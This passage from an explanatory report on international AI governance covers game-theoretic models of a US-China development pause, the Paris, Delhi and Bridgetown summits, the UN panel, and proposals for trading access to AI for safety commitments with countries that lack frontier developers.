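A more valuable prize makes cheating more tempting, while a more dangerous race makes the agreement worth more, so the two changes partly cancel out. But greater danger helps only up to a point, because the agreement depends on the threat to restart the race after cheating. In the original example, once the risk from a race exceeds about 53%, the cheated country does better by staying paused and accepting defeat. Its rival knows this, so the threat fails and no amount of inspection can deter cheating. If control is worth 8, the limit rises to 72%, because the cheated country has more to recover by restarting.

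Gan finds the same problem when the game uses the risks from the simulations. An immediate race then carries an 80% risk, so high that neither country would answer cheating with a race of its own. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to retaliate becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then last until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the deal is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1. An agreement therefore works best when a race is dangerous enough to make the deal valuable, but not so dangerous that neither country would retaliate.

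If the agreement required joint safety research, with the follower doing as much as the leader, cooperation in the main example would last until month 25.5, because the pause would be safer and therefore worth more. Faster restarts and cheaper inspection would also extend cooperation, but none of these measures would stop computing power from growing or the response window from shrinking.

In Gan's model, catch-up time falls only because the follower's research capacity grows during the pause, so freezing the follower's computing power would stop the decline. A freeze would also reopen the dispute over terms, because freezing both countries' computing power would preserve the American advantage in chips for as long as the pause lasted.

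## Countries without frontier developers: summits, the United Nations and shared benefits

A pause negotiated between the United States and China would affect every other country, but most governments have no frontier developer to pause and might be excluded from the talks. They still share the danger from AI. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that a pathogen designed with AI could be released far from where it was designed, and that AI-written fraud can reach people anywhere.

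A strict rule would place little direct burden on a country without frontier developers, since it has no large training runs to test or delay. Yet Chatham House finds that many of these governments put access to AI ahead of rules for it. This priority makes sense because such a country is safer if the leading developers become more careful, whether or not it helped to bring that about, but it gets chips and models only if somebody supplies them.

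### Middle powers and poorer states

Middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have money, sizeable markets and sometimes a part of the supply chain that others cannot replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that the United States has had to coordinate its chip controls with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

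These governments can buy access to models today but fear losing it later, and Chatham House thinks this fear has made them less keen on strict rules. They also spend little on AI compared with the companies. Britain's initial £100 million for its AI safety institute, meant to last two years, was less than the major developers spend in a week.

People in poorer states have much less access to AI. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, but lower prices don't help people without electricity or an internet connection. These states ask for computing power, training and models that work in their own languages. India shares their low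 average incomes but also has a market that no large developer wants to lose.

### The Paris and Delhi summits

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, with a declaration on catastrophic risks that both the United States and China signed. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the agenda had widened to jobs, energy and access. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI.

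The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government thought the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security.

About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the Delhi summit in February 2026, this time including the United States and Britain. The text was easier to accept because its measures for spreading AI were voluntary. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, asked for a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, an amount Nvidia currently earns from data centres in less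 than three days.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Launching the dialogue that September, Secretary-General António Guterres promised that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. He wanted the panel to act as an early-warning system. He had also sent governments a list of ways to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries, including philanthropy, cheap loans, computing credits and shared regional centres.

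The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. Even so, when the General Assembly voted on its members in February 2026, the United States voted against them and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, and 117 voted in favour.

China prefers to work through the United Nations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese institutions, recommends a UN-centred system and criticises export controls and "technological blockades". This position suits China, which is short of chips, and appeals to other governments that want technology. The new World AI Cooperation Organization gives China a second way to reach those governments.

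### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

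Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles for market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That would turn a voluntary text into a trade rule, but he did not explain how it would work.

Barbados and the United Nations hosted a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, which Macron addressed by video. Guterres asked governments at the summit to develop a global framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU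 cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to be able to test AI in their own conditions, and that he again proposed a fund for capacity-building.

The joint call from Bridgetown at the end of the summit was more modest, asking governments only to "begin discussions" on a framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Industry is divided too. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* contrasts the executives who want a slowdown with the heads of Nvidia and Meta, who want to continue at full speed.

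| Text | Who supported it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain |
| UN panel members, February 2026 | 117 countries | United States and Paraguay voted against |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 leaders of countries and 11 of AI organisations, by Macron's count | United States, China, Google and Meta at the launch |

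None of these texts legally binds a developer. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, so it can bind the states that ratify it, but its duties are general. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers consider it and similar international efforts insufficient. A company selling AI across borders faces more legal risk from European Union law than from anything signed at a summit.

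### Access in return for safety commitments

The summits mostly treated access and safety as separate subjects. Dennis and colleagues consider linking the two through benefit sharing, which they define as efforts to speed up other countries' access to the gains from AI. A frontier state could require countries to accept safety commitments in exchange for these gains. As a precedent, they cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger from weapons.

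| What countries would receive | Who could pay | What risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Governments, donors, cloud companies | Someone may train a dangerous model |
| Access to a model on the developer's servers | Companies through lower prices, governments through subsidies | Misuse, though the supplier can monitor it |
| Open-weight models | Developers or public research funds | Misuse that nobody can stop by withdrawing the model |
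| Money | Taxpayers, shareholders or a global fund | Little direct danger from AI |

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, but it is also the one companies and voters have the most reason to resist sharing. The Windfall Clause proposes that developers promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous, perhaps a noticeable fraction of the world's output. This promise would cost a company little until it fell due, when it would cost a great deal. Governments have a poor record on aid. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income.

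Suppose a government without developers would have to spend 5 on supervising its data centres and tracking advanced chips if it joined an agreement. If an American offer of models and computing power is worth 8 and is open only to members of the agreement, the government gains 3 by joining. Now suppose a Chinese supplier offers models worth 6 without conditions, and the government can use only one supplier. The government would gain 6 by staying out and only 3 by joining, so it refuses. To change that decision, the American side must raise its offer to more than 11 or reduce the cost of compliance to less than 2.

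Competition between the United States and China gives small countries bargaining power, but they can use it to get better access to AI without accepting any safety duties. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that this rivalry strongly shapes where AI's benefits go. A joint offer from Washington and Beijing would remove the problem, but each government also uses access to win allies against the other.

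### Certified countries and trade limits on the rest

Trager and colleagues would rely more on market access. They propose an International AI Organization that certifies countries rather than individual companies, as similar bodies do in aviation. To qualify, a country would regulate its own AI industry to a common standard. It might, for example, license every model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

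Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade limits a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks a treaty normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to others. With the condition, each certified country would already have the restrictions in its own law, so a government would have to make an effort only if it wanted to spare an offender.

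Companies would pay for compliance, and exporters in uncertified countries would lose sales. The organisation could reduce the burden on poorer members by monitoring companies for them. If this cut the cost in the earlier example from 5 to 1, the government would gain 7 by joining and prefer that to the Chinese offer of 6.

The monitoring service would also be unequal, because poorer countries would let international staff examine their companies while the United States and China would inspect their own. Trager and colleagues have a good reason for this, since foreign inspectors at a leading developer might learn how to build its models and spread the knowledge. But countries without developers would then have to trust American and Chinese regulators on the risks that matter most to those countries.

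Trager and colleagues find existing international systems encouraging. Annual airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the international aviation body, to 23 in 2019, even though traffic grew enormously. Better aircraft must explain part of that improvement. The share of countries complying with international rules against money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though it is hard to measure whether criminals launder less money.

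The trade threat is weakest against the countries whose participation matters most. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up products made with many of the world's best models, and Washington could retaliate. A small exporter has neither protection. Trager and colleagues also warn that the system could collapse if a few key markets left. They suggest that a smaller group could start first, which would be quicker and give its members an alternative if the wider talks failed, but would be somewhat less legitimate.

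### An experiment with rich and poor players

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested how inequality affects a group that must meet a shared target. Their game was much like the one Hurlstone and colleagues later used. The players were 240 students at a German university, in groups of six. Each player had €40 and could contribute up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group failed to collect €120, its members had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left.

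A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In equal groups, everyone paid €2 a round. In unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and had €28 left, while the other three paid nothing and kept €40. Every group therefore had €36 in the account when players began choosing for themselves. In half of the groups, players could also make non-binding pledges about what they would pay, once before the fourth round and again after the seventh.

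| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The payoffs explain why inequality made agreement harder. If all six players paid €2 in each remaining round, the rich would finish with €26 and the poor with €14. If nobody paid, the rich could expect €20 and the poor €14. Equal payments would therefore leave the poor no better off. Both sides gain only if each poor player pays between €8 and €14 in total over the last seven rounds and each rich player pays the rest, between €14 and €20.

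Successful unequal groups found such a division, with rich and poor members each paying roughly €20 over the whole game. In the unequal groups that failed, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. In the first round of free choice, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. Afterwards, 90% of poor players and 62% of rich players agreed that the rich should have paid more during the free-choice rounds.

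With only ten groups of each kind, the results are suggestive. Successes fell from five to two with inequality, but if inequality had no effect, chance would still produce a drop that large about 17% of the time. The rise from two to six with pledges is somewhat stronger evidence (p = 0.085 in a one-sided test). Tavoni and colleagues did not assign rich players to pay early, so generosity may have caused success or may have been more common in cooperative groups. Rich players also do not always make up the difference. In a later experiment by Spanish researchers, poorer players sometimes gave up to twice as much as richer ones, according to European Scientist's *Do wealthy people contribute less to the fight against climate change*.

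The game is better evidence for Guterres's request for early money than for another declaration, but it differs from AI negotiations. The players knew exactly how much they needed to collect, and Hurlstone and colleagues found much less success when players didn't know the amount. The players were also students rather than governments with voters and rivals, and none of them could use the common account to gain power over the others.

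The poor players' contributions were also more necessary than most countries' contributions are in AI. The rich could have reached €120 alone by paying €4 in every round, but each would have finished with only €12, less than the €20 they could expect from paying nothing. The United States and China could make frontier AI much safer today without help from most of the world, and they would not have to give up more if Barbados contributed nothing.

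### Dependence and danger

A safety treaty could make it permanently harder for other countries to build advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals with thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ training operations, all below California's 10²⁶. Some proposals would let only one international laboratory train larger models. The rules could then stop a country from training its first serious model, while American and Chinese companies kept the models they had already built, unless the treaty covered those too.

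The usual reply is that few countries need to train a frontier model to benefit from one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, whose member states would pool money to develop or buy advanced systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. The arrangement would make up for the lost opportunity only if members had a real say in running it.

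Shared access can itself create dependence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could withdraw the benefits after another country had built its public services around them, or require that country to use one company's cloud. Anthropic's forced withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that the danger is real. Contracts with several suppliers would help, as would a fund that, like the one for ozone, gave recipients as many votes as donors.

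Sharing may also spread the danger that the treaty was supposed to reduce. More people could misuse powerful models, and a country that received advanced technology might join a race it would otherwise have avoided because it now thought it had a chance. Dennis and colleagues suggest providing models through the developer's own servers and renting out computing power that the supplier can monitor. These methods are safer because the supplier can cut off access, but that also leaves the recipient dependent. Open models and purchased chips give the recipient more independence but are less safe, because the supplier can't withdraw them. Money and training avoid much of this trade-off, but they don't give a country the most capable models.

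Dennis and colleagues also consider whether benefit sharing is needed at all, since prices fall and anyone can download good models. This objection was strong in early 2025 but is weaker now that Anthropic has suspended the general release of new frontier models and the US government has shown that it will restrict them. Companies and governments are most likely to hold back the most important models, so ordinary trade may spread older models widely but hardly spread the newest ones.

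Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their five arguments starts from human rights, including the right to share in scientific progress, which governments recognised in 1948. If they are right, a frontier state that demands safety commitments in return for access is bargaining with something it already owes. A supplier could still reasonably refuse to hand over a model that the recipient could not keep from criminals. That would justify security conditions, but not a demand for diplomatic support.

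### What small countries can withhold

A moral claim gives a government no means of enforcing it. Lancieri and colleagues note that companies can evade a rule or leave the market. Some companies have withheld models even from the European Union. A country of 300,000 people that imposed its own testing rule might lose access to the models.

Countries can pool their markets, as Macron's proposal implies, and a developer would find it much harder to abandon 18 countries than one. Some governments also have leverage through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands can refuse to export chipmaking machines, and the Asian countries whose data centres serve Chinese customers can help American controls work or let them fail. Most poor states have neither a large market nor a place in the chip supply chain, so they depend on joining a group that has one or the other.

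Countries without frontier developers would be in a stronger position if the leading powers agreed to restrict their own AI development. A developer that wanted to escape the limits would look for a country outside the agreement with electricity, land and a willing government, so the members would have to persuade every plausible host to refuse. Until there is such an agreement, the leading powers can get most of the safety they want from each other, and countries without developers have to ask for a share of the benefits before they have much to offer in return.
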